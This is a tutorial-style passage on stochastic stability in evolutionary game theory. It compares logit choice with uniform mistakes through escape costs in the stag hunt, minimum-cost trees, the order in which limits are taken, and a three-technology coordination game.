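# Logit choice and uniform mistakes: what it costs a population to leave a coordination equilibrium

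## How mistakes move a population from one convention to another

Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members meet repeatedly, mostly as strangers, and adjust their behaviour by simple rules of thumb. Much of it concerns coordination games, in which each player does best by doing what the others do, such as driving on the left where others do or buying the operating system that colleagues use. These games have several equilibria, states in which nobody gains by changing alone, and the usual tools of game theory don't determine which one a population will settle on.

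Stochastic stability is the best-known account of how mistakes move a population between conventions. People occasionally make mistakes. Most have no lasting effect, because the person soon goes back to doing what everyone else does, but once in a long while enough mistakes accumulate to tip the whole population into a different equilibrium. Over a very long time the population therefore visits every equilibrium, and if mistakes are rare it usually spends nearly all its time in just one. Foster and Young introduced the idea to game theory in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), with noise acting on the population as a whole. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), and Young, in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), moved the noise into individual choices and made all mistakes equally likely, however much payoff a person loses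 by them. Lawrence Blume, in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993), made mistakes rarer when they lose a person more payoff. The two treatments can favour different equilibria because they can differ on how hard it is for a population to leave each one.

### A population and a game

Each of N people plays one strategy of the game, and the population state is the share of people playing each strategy. A strategy's payoff is what it would earn on average against a randomly drawn member of the population. At each time step, only one person, chosen at random, can switch strategies. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018) use this setup in *Positive feedback in coordination games*. The person revising compares the strategies' payoffs at the current state and does not try to predict how the population will change. In *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double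 limit* (Sandholm and Staudigl, 2016), she also accounts for the effect of her own switch on the state, which matters in a small population but becomes negligible as N grows.

For a game, the stag hunt will do. Two hunters choose separately what to go after. A hare feeds a hunter whatever the other one does, but a stag takes two. Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (lecture notes that share their title with Foster and Young's paper), uses these payoffs:

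| Own choice | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag (strategy 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Hare (strategy 2) | 2 | 2 |

Let x be the share of the population hunting stag. Stag then has an average payoff of 3x, and hare always has a payoff of 2. The best response is the strategy with the higher payoff at the current state, so it is stag when x is above 2/3 and hare when x is below 2/3.

A convention is a state in which everyone plays the same strategy and no one gains by deviating alone. This game has two, all-Stag and all-Hare. Each has a basin of attraction, the set of population states from which best responses lead back to it. If x is the share of the population playing Stag, the basin of all-Stag is x > 2/3 and the basin of all-Hare is x < 2/3. At x = 2/3 the two strategies have the same payoff, and the population can move toward either convention. The threshold of a convention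 is the share of the population that must deviate before others want to follow. It is one third for all-Stag and two thirds for all-Hare. Without mistakes, a population that starts inside a basin moves to that basin's convention and stays there.

All-Stag is payoff-dominant because everyone earns 3 there, compared with 2 in all-Hare. It is also more fragile, since a lone deviator from all-Stag earns 2 instead of 3 and loses a1 = 1, while a lone deviator from all-Hare earns 0 instead of 2 and loses a2 = 2. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one from which a lone deviator loses more, which here is all-Hare. This criterion goes back to the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. The stag hunt is interesting because risk dominance and payoff dominance select different equilibria.

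In a potential game, changes in a single function of the population state give every player's gain from switching strategies. For the stag hunt in a large population, 1.5x² − 2x is such a function, where x is the share hunting stag. Its slope, 3x − 2, is what a hare hunter gains by switching to stag.

### Two rules for mistakes

Under uniform mistakes, often called best response with mutations, a player revising her strategy plays the best response with probability 1 − exp(-beta). Otherwise she plays one of the other strategies, each with equal probability. Revising players respond to the population's current play in the model of Mailath and colleagues, and to an incomplete sample of past play in *The Evolution of Conventions*.

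Under logit choice, the probability that a reviser chooses a strategy is proportional to exp(beta × its payoff), where beta is the precision of choice. At beta = 0 she picks every strategy with equal probability, and as beta grows she comes closer to always picking the best response. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, traces the rule to work in psychology from the 1920s. The rule also follows if the reviser sees each payoff with a random disturbance from a particular distribution added.

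Writing the uniform mistake probability as exp(-beta) puts the two rules on one scale. Staudigl (2012) does this in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, with his own symbol for the noise. At beta = 4, about one reviser in 55 errs under uniform mistakes, in either convention. Under logit choice, about one in 56 errs in all-Stag, where a mistake lowers the payoff by 1, and about one in 3,000 errs in all-Hare, where it lowers the payoff by 2.

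Both rules approach exact best response as beta grows, but the details of how mistakes occur still matter because the long run depends on the relative odds of very rare events. If one event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each month and another has a one-in-a-billion chance, both chances are negligible next month, but over a long enough period the first event happens a thousand times as often.

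### The cost of a step

To compare rare events one needs a measure of how fast each becomes improbable as noise vanishes. The step cost of a revision is that rate:

step cost = limit, as beta goes to infinity, of −ln(probability of the step) / beta

The population moves from one state to the next when a randomly picked person who plays strategy i chooses strategy j. The probability of picking such a person is x_i, the share of the population that plays i.

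For a mistake under uniform mistakes, with m wrong strategies to choose from, the probability is x_i × exp(-beta) / m. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and dividing by beta gives

1 + (ln m − ln x_i) / beta

and the second term disappears as beta grows. Every mistake therefore costs exactly 1. How many people were playing strategy i makes no difference, and neither does the number of wrong strategies on offer. A best response costs 0, because its probability does not shrink.

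For logit choice, write p* for the highest payoff at the current state and p_j for the payoff of the chosen strategy. Dividing the top and bottom of the logit formula by exp(beta × p*) turns the probability of choosing j into

exp(-beta × (p* − p_j)) / (sum over all strategies k of exp(-beta × (p* − p_k)))

As beta grows, every term in the denominator goes to zero except those of the best responses, which each equal 1. The denominator therefore approaches the number of best responses, and its logarithm divided by beta goes to zero. This leaves p* − p_j, the best payoff minus the chosen payoff. So under logit choice, the cost of a step is the deviator's opportunity cost, the payoff she gives up by not playing a best response at the current state.

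The two rules assign different costs to a mistake near the edge of a basin. When 70 per cent of the population hunts stag, stag yields 2.1 and hare yields 2. A stag hunter who switches to hare by mistake loses 0.1, which is the cost of her mistake under logit choice. Under uniform mistakes the cost is 1, the same as for the first deviator, and it drops to 0 only when hare yields as much as stag.

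Logit and uniform costs are also in different units. Multiplying every payoff in the table by ten raises the logit costs tenfold but leaves the uniform costs at 1 per mistake. Costs can therefore be compared between conventions only under the same rule.

### From steps to an escape

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Logarithms turn products into sums, so step costs add, and the probability of a path with total cost C shrinks roughly like exp(-beta × C). The escape cost of a convention is the smallest total cost of any path that leaves its basin of attraction. As noise vanishes, the population almost always leaves along a lowest-cost path, and the expected wait before it reaches another convention grows like exp(beta × escape cost), as Sandholm and Staudigl set out.

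A population of twelve that starts in all-Stag reaches the edge of the basin when four hunters have switched to hare, leaving x = 8/12. Under uniform mistakes, those four switches have a total cost of 4. Under logit choice, the first hunter to switch gives up a payoff of 1. The second gives up only 0.75, because stag's payoff has fallen to 3 × 11/12 = 2.75, and the next two give up 0.5 and 0.25, for a total cost of 2.5. Hare is then at least as good as stag, so the remaining hunters can switch at no further cost.

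For a population to leave all-Hare, eight players must hunt stag by mistake. Under uniform mistakes, each deviation counts as 1, for a total of 8. Under logit choice, each deviation counts as the payoff the player loses by making it. That loss is 2 for the first player and falls by 0.25 with each further deviator, reaching 0.25 for the eighth, for a total of 9.

| Escape from | Uniform mistakes: total (per member) | Logit choice: total (per member) |
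|---|---|---|
| All-Stag | 4 (0.33) | 2.5 (0.21) |
| All-Hare | 8 (0.67) | 9 (0.75) |

All-Hare is harder to leave than All-Stag under either rule, and the gap is much wider under logit choice. In large populations, the share of members who must make a mistake under the uniform rule equals the width of the basin, and the sum of payoff losses per member under logit choice becomes the area of a triangle.

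Sandholm compares escaping an equilibrium to swimming upstream. Under uniform mistakes, the current is equally strong everywhere, so the difficulty depends only on the distance. Under logit choice, the current varies along the way, so a short swim against a fast current can be harder than a long swim against a slow one.

With two strategies, a population can leave a convention only by players switching to the other strategy. A third strategy makes the most likely escape path much harder to find, because players can switch to different strategies and each mistake changes the probability of the next. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that in large populations the most likely escape under logit choice still repeats a single kind of mistake, provided the game has the marginal bandwagon property (strategy i's advantage over j is largest when the other player plays i).

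### Trees, and the convention that lasts

Because mistakes make every state reachable from every other, the long-run fraction of time the population spends in each state does not depend on where it started. A convention is stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays positive as noise goes to zero. Sandholm and Staudigl use a slightly weaker test, which allows the probability to fall to zero as long as it does not fall exponentially in beta.

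Sandholm computed these long-run fractions for 100 hunters playing the stag hunt above, in which everyone is better off if all hunt stag. When a tenth of revisers chose at random, at least 88 hunters hunted hare nearly all the time. Under logit choice with beta = 4, 99 or 100 hunted hare virtually all the time.

With two conventions, the one with the higher escape cost is stochastically stable. With three or more, it also matters where an escape leads, so we compare trees. A tree rooted at a convention is a set of arrows between conventions, with exactly one arrow out of every convention except the root, such that following the arrows from anywhere ends at the root. The cost of an arrow is the cost of the lowest-cost path from the convention at its tail to the convention at its head, and the cost of a tree is the sum over its arrows. The stochastically stable convention is the root of the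 lowest-cost tree.

Suppose there are conventions A, B and C, with the following total transition costs. The numbers are invented.

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 6 |
| B | 7 | – | 2 |
| C | 8 | 1 | – |

Three trees lead to each root, so there are nine to add up.

| Root | Both others go straight to the root | The two others form a chain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
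| A | B→A, C→A: 7 + 8 = 15 | B→C→A: 2 + 8 = 10; C→B→A: 1 + 7 = 8 | 8 |
| B | A→B, C→B: 5 + 1 = 6 | A→C→B: 6 + 1 = 7; C→A→B: 8 + 5 = 13 | 6 |
| C | A→C, B→C: 6 + 2 = 8 | A→B→C: 5 + 2 = 7; B→A→C: 7 + 6 = 13 | 7 |

B is stochastically stable and A ranks last, even though A is the hardest convention to leave. The escape cost is 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The population moves easily between B and C, but moving from either of them to A has a cost of at least 7, so the population leaves the pair less easily than it leaves A.

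Trees give the right answer because of a standard fact about Markov chains, processes in which the next step depends only on the current state. The long-run weight of a state is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted there, and each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. When each probability is roughly exp(-beta × cost), the product is exp(-beta × cost of the tree), and for large beta the lowest-cost tree dominates the sum. As a check, A's lowest-cost tree in the example costs 2 more than B's, so the weight of A relative to B should be about exp(-2 × beta). The flow from A to B is then exp(-2 × beta) × exp(-5 × beta) = exp(-7 × beta), which matches the flow from B to A.

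Blume shows that logit choice in a potential game can be analyzed without trees, because the long-run probabilities have an explicit formula, and that these probabilities concentrate where the potential is highest as noise vanishes. In the stag hunt, the potential 1.5x² − 2x is 0 at all-Hare and −0.5 at all-Stag, so all-Hare is stochastically stable. Every symmetric two-by-two coordination game has a potential, and its maximum is at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Mailath and colleagues had already reached the same equilibrium for large populations under uniform mistakes. *The Evolution of Conventions* had found much the same for two-by-two games, but showed that stochastic stability and risk dominance can select different equilibria in larger ones.

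### Why noise vanishes before the population grows

Results of this kind usually involve two limits, in which noise goes to zero (beta goes to infinity) and the population size N goes to infinity. The convention is to take the noise limit first, with N fixed, and then let N grow.

The analysis takes noise to zero before letting the population size N grow, partly because, as Staudigl argues, this order captures large populations of people who nearly always choose what is best for them at the moment and only occasionally experiment. It also simplifies the arithmetic. At moderate noise, the number of ways to make mistakes matters. Among 100 people, for example, there are 100 ways to have one deviator and 4,950 ways to have two, and these counts push the population towards mixed states. With N fixed and beta growing, exp(-beta × cost) overwhelms any such count, so only the costs matter. Letting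 N grow afterwards makes the individual steps so fine that a sum over steps becomes an integral along a continuous path. Sandholm and Staudigl prove that, under mild conditions, the lowest-cost discrete paths converge in cost per member to the lowest-cost continuous ones. Their proof needs step costs that vary continuously with payoffs, so it covers logit choice but not uniform mistakes, for which counting the mistakes is enough.

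If the order of limits is reversed, so that noise stays fixed while N grows, individual errors average out and the population stays near a state in which a small, steady share of people deviate. When a tenth of revisers choose at random in the stag hunt, the two stable states have 5 and 95 per cent of the population hunting stag, so neither is a convention in the strict sense.

In an example from Sandholm, adapted from Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, the two orders of limits give different answers. Players do better by differing from each other, and those revising their strategies imitate successful players, apart from rare random switches. With random switches at a rate of 0.1 and 10,000 players, the population stays close to a mixture in which 63 per cent play one of the strategies. If the population is instead fixed at 100 and the rate of random switches falls towards zero, imitation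 eventually brings everyone to the same strategy. Once no one plays the other strategy, there is nobody to copy it from, so only a random switch can bring it back. In the limit, the population spends all its time with everyone playing the same strategy.

Imitation is a different rule from logit choice and uniform mistakes. For symmetric coordination games with two actions, where revisers respond to payoffs directly, Sandholm proved earlier that the two limits can be taken in either order with the same result. How the order affects selection in general was still an open question when Staudigl wrote in 2012.

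## Two actions, one population: the size of the basin and the area of a triangle

When a game has only two strategies, the population can only move along a line between everyone playing strategy 1 and everyone playing strategy 2. Both escape costs then have short formulas that depend only on a1 and a2, the losses of a lone deviator from each equilibrium.

### Where the formulas come from

Suppose a share y of the population has already left equilibrium 1 and plays strategy 2. The next reviser meets a strategy-1 player with probability 1 − y, and against that player strategy 2 earns a1 less than strategy 1. With probability y she meets a strategy-2 player, and then strategy 2 earns a2 more. If she deviates too, her average loss is

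(1 − y) × a1 − y × a2 = a1 − (a1 + a2) × y

The first deviator loses the full a1, because y is still zero. Each deviation reduces the loss from the next one, and the loss reaches zero at y = a1/(a1 + a2), the threshold of equilibrium 1. Beyond this threshold strategy 2 is the best response, so everyone else can switch without loss. Switching back and forth only adds mistakes, so the total loss is smallest when people switch one after another.

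Under uniform mistakes each of these switches costs 1, so the escape cost per member of the population is simply the threshold:

uniform escape cost from equilibrium 1 = a1 / (a1 + a2)

Under logit choice the escape cost is the sum of the losses. On a graph of the loss against y, the line starts at height a1 and falls to zero at the threshold. The sum of the losses, per member, is the area of the triangle under that line:

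logit escape cost from equilibrium 1 = ½ × a1 × a1/(a1 + a2) = a1² / (2 × (a1 + a2))

For equilibrium 2, a1 and a2 change places. Hwang and Rey-Bellet draw the same triangle and describe its area as the threshold weighted by the average loss of the people who deviate. That average is a1/2, because the loss falls linearly from a1 for the first deviator to almost nothing for the last. The logit cost depends on a1 twice because a larger a1 makes the triangle both taller and wider.

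### A worked game

*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) uses the following game to study how players' attitudes to risk change the long-run outcome. The calculations below are for risk-neutral players, who care only about average payoffs.

| Own choice | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 4 | 0 |
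| Strategy 2 | 2 | 3 |

A lone deviator from equilibrium 1 earns 2 instead of 4, so a1 = 2. A lone deviator from equilibrium 2 earns 0 instead of 3, so a2 = 3. Equilibrium 1 gives everyone a higher payoff, but equilibrium 2 is risk-dominant.

| Escape from | Loss of the first deviator | Threshold (uniform cost) | Area of the triangle (logit cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium 1 | 2 | 0.4 | ½ × 2 × 0.4 = 0.4 |
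| Equilibrium 2 | 3 | 0.6 | ½ × 3 × 0.6 = 0.9 |

Leaving equilibrium 1 has the same cost under logit choice and uniform mistakes only because the average loss on the way out happens to be 1, the cost of each mistake under the uniform rule.

In a population of 20, eight people must err to leave equilibrium 1 and twelve to leave equilibrium 2. Under logit choice, the triangles give 20 × 0.4 = 8 and 20 × 0.9 = 18 units of lost payoff. Adding up the losses person by person gives slightly more. The eight deviators from equilibrium 1 lose 2, 1.75, 1.5 and so on down to 0.25, for a total of 9. The twelve deviators from equilibrium 2 lose 3, 2.75 and so on down to 0.25, for a total of 19.5. These totals are larger because people deviate one at a time, so the losses fall in steps that lie above the triangle's sloping side. The excess is half of the first deviator's loss, here 1 and 1.5. It stays the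 same size in larger populations, so the excess per member shrinks to zero as the population grows.

Doubling every payoff in the table makes the losses 4 and 6 but leaves the thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6. The triangles keep their bases and become twice as tall, so only the logit costs change, to 0.8 and 1.8. For logit choice this is the same as doubling beta, because the choice probabilities depend only on beta times the payoffs. Without knowing beta, we therefore can't infer much from a logit cost of 0.4 about how often a population will leave a convention. Raising the payoffs is also one way to tell the two rules apart in data, since it should make mistakes rarer under logit choice but not under uniform mistakes.

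Adding 5 to both payoffs in the second column makes the rows (4, 5) and (2, 8). A player now gets 5 more whenever the other person plays strategy 2, whatever she does herself, so the losses are still 2 and 3, and all four escape costs stay the same. But the payoff-dominant equilibrium changes from equilibrium 1, which pays 4, to equilibrium 2, which now pays 8. Under these two rules, how well off people are in a convention makes no difference to how hard it is to leave.

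### Why both rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium

Dividing one escape cost by the other removes the common factor a1 + a2:

| | Cost of leaving 1, divided by cost of leaving 2 | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mistakes | a1/a2 | 2/3 |
| Logit choice | (a1/a2)² | 4/9 |

A positive ratio is below 1 exactly when its square is, so the two rules always agree on which equilibrium is harder to leave and therefore stochastically stable. This is equilibrium 2 if a2 is larger than a1, and equilibrium 1 if a1 is larger. In both cases it is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which completes the proof for large populations.

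The rules can still differ a lot in how strongly they favour it. The gap between the two escape costs is (a2 − a1)/(a1 + a2) under uniform mistakes and (a2² − a1²)/(2 × (a1 + a2)) = (a2 − a1)/2 under logit choice. In the example, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.5. If the losses were 10 and 11 instead of 2 and 3, the logit gap would still be 0.5, because it depends only on the difference between the losses, but the uniform gap would shrink to about 0.05, because it depends on that difference relative to their sum.

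In small populations, the uniform rule can fail to select a single equilibrium. With losses of 12 and 13, the thresholds are 0.48 and 0.52. In a population of 11, leaving either equilibrium then takes six mistakes, so both are stochastically stable. This is why Mohammadi and colleagues state their selection results only for populations above some minimum size. With risk-neutral players, uniform mistakes can produce such a tie but never select the risk-dominated equilibrium alone. Logit choice produces no tie in this example. Summing the losses person by person, as in Mohammadi and colleagues' formulas, gives a total gap of (N + 1) × (a2 − a1)/2, which is 6 here and zero only if the losses are equal.

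### Other rules that agree

Uniform mistakes and logit choice belong to a large family of rules. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) describes each rule by a cost function c(d), the step cost of a mistake that loses payoff d. The cost must be zero for a switch that brings a gain, positive for one that brings a loss, and never lower for a larger loss. For any loss d > 0, uniform mistakes have c(d) = 1 and logit choice has c(d) = d.

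Probit choice is a third member. The reviser sees each payoff with a normally distributed disturbance added, and Sandholm shows that c(d) = d²/4 when the variance of the disturbance measures the noise. Staudigl scales the noise differently and gets d²/2, which changes only the units. Big losses deter people more than under logit choice because the normal distribution has thinner tails than the distribution behind logit, so disturbances large enough to hide a big loss are rarer.

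All these rules select the same equilibrium, and the reason takes only a few lines. On the way out of equilibrium 1, the loss falls in a straight line from a1 to zero, and each unit of payoff by which it falls takes a share 1/(a1 + a2) of the population. The escape cost per member is therefore

(area under the curve c from 0 to a1) / (a1 + a2)

For equilibrium 2 it is the area under the same curve from 0 to a2, divided by the same number. The curve lies above zero, so whatever its shape, the longer stretch has the larger area, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is harder to leave.

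The argument also covers people who mix rules. Suppose a person errs in the uniform way on half of her revisions and in the logit way on the other half. Her chance of a mistake is roughly the average of exp(-beta) and exp(-beta × d), and as noise vanishes the larger of the two makes up nearly all of it, so the step cost is 1 or d, whichever is smaller. Here are the escape costs for the example game under all four rules:

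| Rule | Step cost of losing d | Leaving equilibrium 1 | Leaving equilibrium 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mistakes | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Half uniform, half logit | smaller of 1 and d | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Logit choice | d | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Probit choice | d²/4 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, proves a much more general version. Different people may follow different rules, and one person may alternate between several. The risk-dominant convention remains stochastically stable, though perhaps not uniquely, as long as no rule makes a switch more likely when the person would lose more by switching. His proof also covers populations in which people meet only some of the others.

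### What the rules must have in common

The condition behind this agreement comes from Blume's *How Noise Matters*, a 1994 working paper published in a journal in 2003. Blume writes the odds that a reviser picks strategy 1 over strategy 2 as exp(beta × g(D)), where D is the payoff advantage of strategy 1 and g never falls as D rises. Under logit choice, g(D) = D. Under uniform mistakes, g(D) in the limit is +1 when strategy 1 is better and −1 when it is worse.

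Blume calls a rule skew-symmetric if g(−D) = −g(D), meaning that a given payoff advantage shifts the odds by the same amount whichever strategy has it. He proves that with linear payoffs every skew-symmetric rule selects the risk-dominant equilibrium once the population is large enough. The rule selects an equilibrium according to the sign of the average of g(D) over all population states. In the example game, D rises linearly from −3, when everyone plays strategy 2, to +2, when everyone plays strategy 1. The values of g between −2 and +2 cancel, leaving only those between −3 and −2, which are negative, so the rule selects equilibrium 2.

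Blume also proves the converse. If a rule is not skew-symmetric, there is some coordination game in which it selects the risk-dominated equilibrium. For example, suppose a mistake that loses d has a step cost of d for people leaving strategy 1 and 2 × d for people leaving strategy 2, perhaps because strategy 2 is a habit that people find hard to drop. Let the losses be a1 = 6 and a2 = 5, so that equilibrium 1 is risk-dominant. Leaving equilibrium 1 costs 36/22, or about 1.6, and leaving equilibrium 2 costs 50/22, or about 2.3, so the rule selects equilibrium 2. Blume's proof uses a game in which the two losses are nearly equal, so that even a slight bias in the rule is enough to select the risk-dominated equilibrium.

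Not every bias has this effect. Blume considers people who err k times as often in one direction as in the other, with k fixed as the noise vanishes. The step cost in the more frequent direction is 1 − (ln k)/beta, which approaches 1, so the selection does not change. But mistakes may have to be very rare before this holds. In the example game with 20 people, let mistakes towards strategy 1 be ten times as frequent as mistakes towards strategy 2. Moving from equilibrium 2 to equilibrium 1 takes twelve of the frequent mistakes, and moving back takes eight of the rare ones. If e is the probability of a rare mistake, the long-run odds of equilibrium 1 against equilibrium 2 are roughly 10¹² × e⁴, so equilibrium 2 is more likely only when e is below about one in a thousand.

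Blume also asks which random disturbances to payoffs lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium. They do so if the disturbances to the two payoffs are independent, have the same distribution and can be arbitrarily large in either direction, because their difference is then symmetric. In his counterexample, people see one strategy's payoff exactly and misjudge the other's. They sometimes overrate it badly, and far less often underrate it by the same amount. The errors average zero, but almost all the large ones are overestimates, and the population ends up at the risk-dominated equilibrium.

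A rule may also depend on the payoffs themselves, not only on their difference. Maruta (2002), in *Binary games with state dependent Stochastic choice*, separates two effects that lead people to switch strategies. The aspiration effect comes from dissatisfaction with what one's own strategy earns, and the imitation effect comes from the attraction of what the other strategy earns. Maruta finds that behaviour driven mainly by aspiration tends to lead to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while behaviour driven mainly by imitation tends to lead to the maximin equilibrium, the one whose strategy has the better worst case. The risk-dominant equilibrium is selected in every linear game only if the two effects cancel exactly, so that only the payoff difference matters.

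A variant of the example game, with invented numbers, shows how aspiration can change the outcome. Adding 3 to both payoffs in the first column makes the rows (7, 0) and (5, 3). The losses are still 2 and 3, so uniform mistakes and logit choice still favour equilibrium 2. If instead the step cost of a mistake equals the person's current payoff, contented people rarely experiment. Leaving equilibrium 1 then costs 2.24 per member and leaving equilibrium 2 costs 2.16, so the population settles on equilibrium 1, where everyone earns 7.

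### Payoffs that do not follow a straight line

Random matching makes payoffs linear in the population shares, but in many situations they are not linear. The value of joining a network, for instance, may grow faster as more people join. The region is then no longer a triangle, and logit choice and uniform mistakes can give different results even with only two strategies.

Blume gives an example in which strategy 1's advantage is −A + (A + B) × p², where p is the share of the population playing it. Uniform mistakes select strategy 1 if B is more than 3 × A, and logit choice selects it if B is more than 2 × A. Suppose A = 2, B = 5, and strategy 1 is joining a network. Joining is the better choice once p exceeds 0.53, so leaving the empty network takes mistakes by 53 per cent of the population, and leaving the full one takes mistakes by 47 per cent. Under uniform mistakes, the network therefore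 stays empty in the long run. Under logit choice, the cost of leaving the empty network is 0.71 and the cost of leaving the full one is 1.05, so everyone joins. The full network is harder to leave under logit choice, despite its slightly narrower basin, because a person who quits it loses up to 5, while a person who joins the empty one loses at most 2.

Sandholm separates width from depth with an even simpler example. Strategy 2 is better by 1 as long as fewer than two thirds of the population play strategy 1, and beyond that point strategy 1 is better by a constant k. Uniform mistakes select equilibrium 2 for every k, because its basin is twice as wide. Under logit choice, the difficulty of leaving an equilibrium is the width of its basin times the payoff advantage there, which is 2/3 × 1 for equilibrium 2 and 1/3 × k for equilibrium 1, so equilibrium 1 is selected once k is above 2. Probit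 choice uses the square of k instead, so it selects equilibrium 1 once k is above about 1.41. Sandholm also constructs games in which logit choice selects a different equilibrium from both uniform mistakes and probit choice.

In games like these, a coordination equilibrium is stochastically stable under every rule in his family if and only if its strategy meets a condition he calls stochastic dominance. The condition is that, for every a ≥ 0, the set of population states in which the strategy leads by more than a is at least as large as the set in which the other strategy does. With linear payoffs, strategy 1 leads by more than a in a share (a1 − a)/(a1 + a2) of the states and strategy 2 in a share (a2 − a)/(a1 + a2), as long as a is smaller than both losses. The share for the strategy with the larger loss is therefore at least as large at every a, so stochastic dominance is the same as risk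 dominance.

### The exact long-run distribution

Because the population moves along a line, one person at a time, the share of time it spends in each state has an exact formula at any level of noise. Blume derives it by leaving the reviser out of the population she plays against, so that she faces N − 1 others. If M of them play strategy 1, its advantage is

D(M) = (a1 + a2) × M/(N − 1) − a2

The number of strategy-1 players rises from M to M + 1 when one of the N − M strategy-2 players revises and picks strategy 1. It falls back from M + 1 to M when one of the M + 1 strategy-1 players revises and picks strategy 2. Both revisers see M strategy-1 players among the others, so both compare the same payoffs. On a line, the population cannot cross from M to M + 1 twice without crossing back in between, so in the long run the two crossings happen equally often. Under logit choice this gives

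P(M + 1) / P(M) = (N − M)/(M + 1) × exp(beta × D(M))

where P(M) is the long-run share of time with M people on strategy 1. Multiplying these ratios from 0 upwards gives the whole distribution:

P(M) / P(0) = (number of ways to pick M people out of N) × exp(beta × [D(0) + D(1) + ... + D(M − 1)])

For uniform mistakes with probability e = exp(-beta), the factor exp(beta × D) becomes (1 − e)/e at states where strategy 1 is better and e/(1 − e) at states where it is worse.

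There is only one way for everyone to play strategy 1, and the sum of all the D's is N × (a1 − a2)/2. Under logit choice, the odds of equilibrium 1 against equilibrium 2 are therefore exp(-beta × N × (a2 − a1)/2) for every beta and N, not only in the limit. With 20 people in the example game, these odds are exp(-10 × beta). Under uniform mistakes they are (e/(1 − e))⁴, where the exponent is twelve mistakes minus eight.

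To see what this means at a moderate noise level, set beta to 2.3, so that one reviser in ten errs under the uniform rule:

| People on strategy 1 (of 20) | Share of time, uniform mistakes | Share of time, logit choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 98% |
| 1 | 27% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 0.00000001% |

Under both rules the population spends nearly all its time close to equilibrium 2, although it may take extremely long to get there from the other equilibrium. Near equilibrium 2, about two people are typically playing the other action under uniform mistakes. Under logit choice usually nobody is, because a mistake lowers the player's payoff by 3 and is therefore about a hundred times rarer than under uniform mistakes.

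The formula also shows why selection under logit choice does not depend on noise being tiny. There are as many ways to pick M people to play strategy 1 as to pick M people to play strategy 2, so the ratio of the first state's probability to the second's is exp(beta × (N − 2M) × (a2 − a1)/2). If equilibrium 2 is risk-dominant, this ratio is above 1 for every M below half the population. More noise brings it closer to 1 but never below 1.

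### Noise first or population first

Taking the logarithm of the formula for P(M) and dividing by beta × N separates it into two parts:

ln(P(M)/P(0)) / (beta × N) = [D(0) + ... + D(M − 1)] / N + ln(number of ways to pick M people) / (beta × N)

The first part does not contain beta. As N grows, it approaches the potential of the game, which is the area under the advantage of strategy 1 from 0 to x, where x is the share playing strategy 1. In the example game this is 2.5x² − 3x. It is 0 at equilibrium 2, falls to −0.9 at the edge of the basin, and rises to −0.5 at equilibrium 1. The logit escape costs are the drops to the lowest point, 0.9 from equilibrium 2 and 0.4 from equilibrium 1.

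The second part contains the count of states, which could make the order of limits matter. A group of N people has 2^N subsets, so this part is at most about 0.69/beta for every N. It goes to zero as beta grows, whether N goes to infinity before, after or at the same time.

Sandholm proves this for every rule in his family, with linear or non-linear payoffs, and for all states, not just the two conventions. In a large population with little noise, the long-run share of time in a state shrinks like exp(-beta × N × gap), where the gap is the highest potential minus the potential at that state. Each rule has its own potential, built from its own step costs. For uniform mistakes, the potential in the example game falls to −0.6 with slope −1, then rises to −0.2 with slope 1.

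With noise held fixed, a large population keeps a small share of deviators, as in the stag hunt. In the example game, that share falls to zero as noise vanishes, and the population reaches equilibrium 2, as it does when noise vanishes first.

The proof relies on the explicit formula for the distribution, which requires the population to move along a line. Sandholm left games with more than two strategies as an open and difficult problem.

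## Three competing technologies: where the two rules pick different winners

With a third strategy, each deviator can make either of two mistakes, and a single sum no longer gives the escape cost. If ten people leave convention 1 one after another and each can go to strategy 2 or strategy 3, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. Under uniform mistakes every one of these sequences costs 10, so the escape cost is the smallest number of deviators that can reach the edge of the basin. Under logit choice the cost depends on which strategies the deviators choose, and can also depend on the order in which they switch.

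Sandholm and Staudigl noted in 2016 that general results for payoff-dependent mistakes covered only two-strategy games, apart from special cases such as logit choice in potential games.

### A game with three technologies

Hwang and Rey-Bellet illustrate the problem with a choice between three technologies, such as the operating systems Windows, OSX and Linux. When two users of technology i meet, each earns bi, which reflects the quality of the technology. When users of different technologies meet, one gains a small amount d and the other loses d. The numbers in this table are invented:

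| Own technology | Other uses 1 | Other uses 2 | Other uses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b1 = 10 | −d = −1 | d = 1 |
| 2 | d = 1 | b2 = 9 | −d = −1 |
| 3 | −d = −1 | d = 1 | b3 = 7 |

Each technology is a convention. The payoff that a lone deviator loses now depends on which strategy she switches to, so a12 denotes her loss from playing strategy 2 in convention 1. In this game, a12 = 10 − 1 = 9 and a13 = 10 + 1 = 11.

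The game has the marginal bandwagon property, which Michihiro Kandori and Rafael Rob introduced in a 1998 paper on technology choice. In symbols, with Aij for the payoff of playing i against j, the condition is

Aii − Aji > Aik − Ajk for all distinct i, j and k

Technology 1's advantage over technology 2 is 10 − 1 = 9 against a user of technology 1, but only 1 + 1 = 2 against a user of technology 3. So when someone switches from technology 3 to technology 1, technology 1's advantage increases over technology 2 as well as over technology 3. In the general version of the game, the property holds whenever every b is larger than 3 × d.

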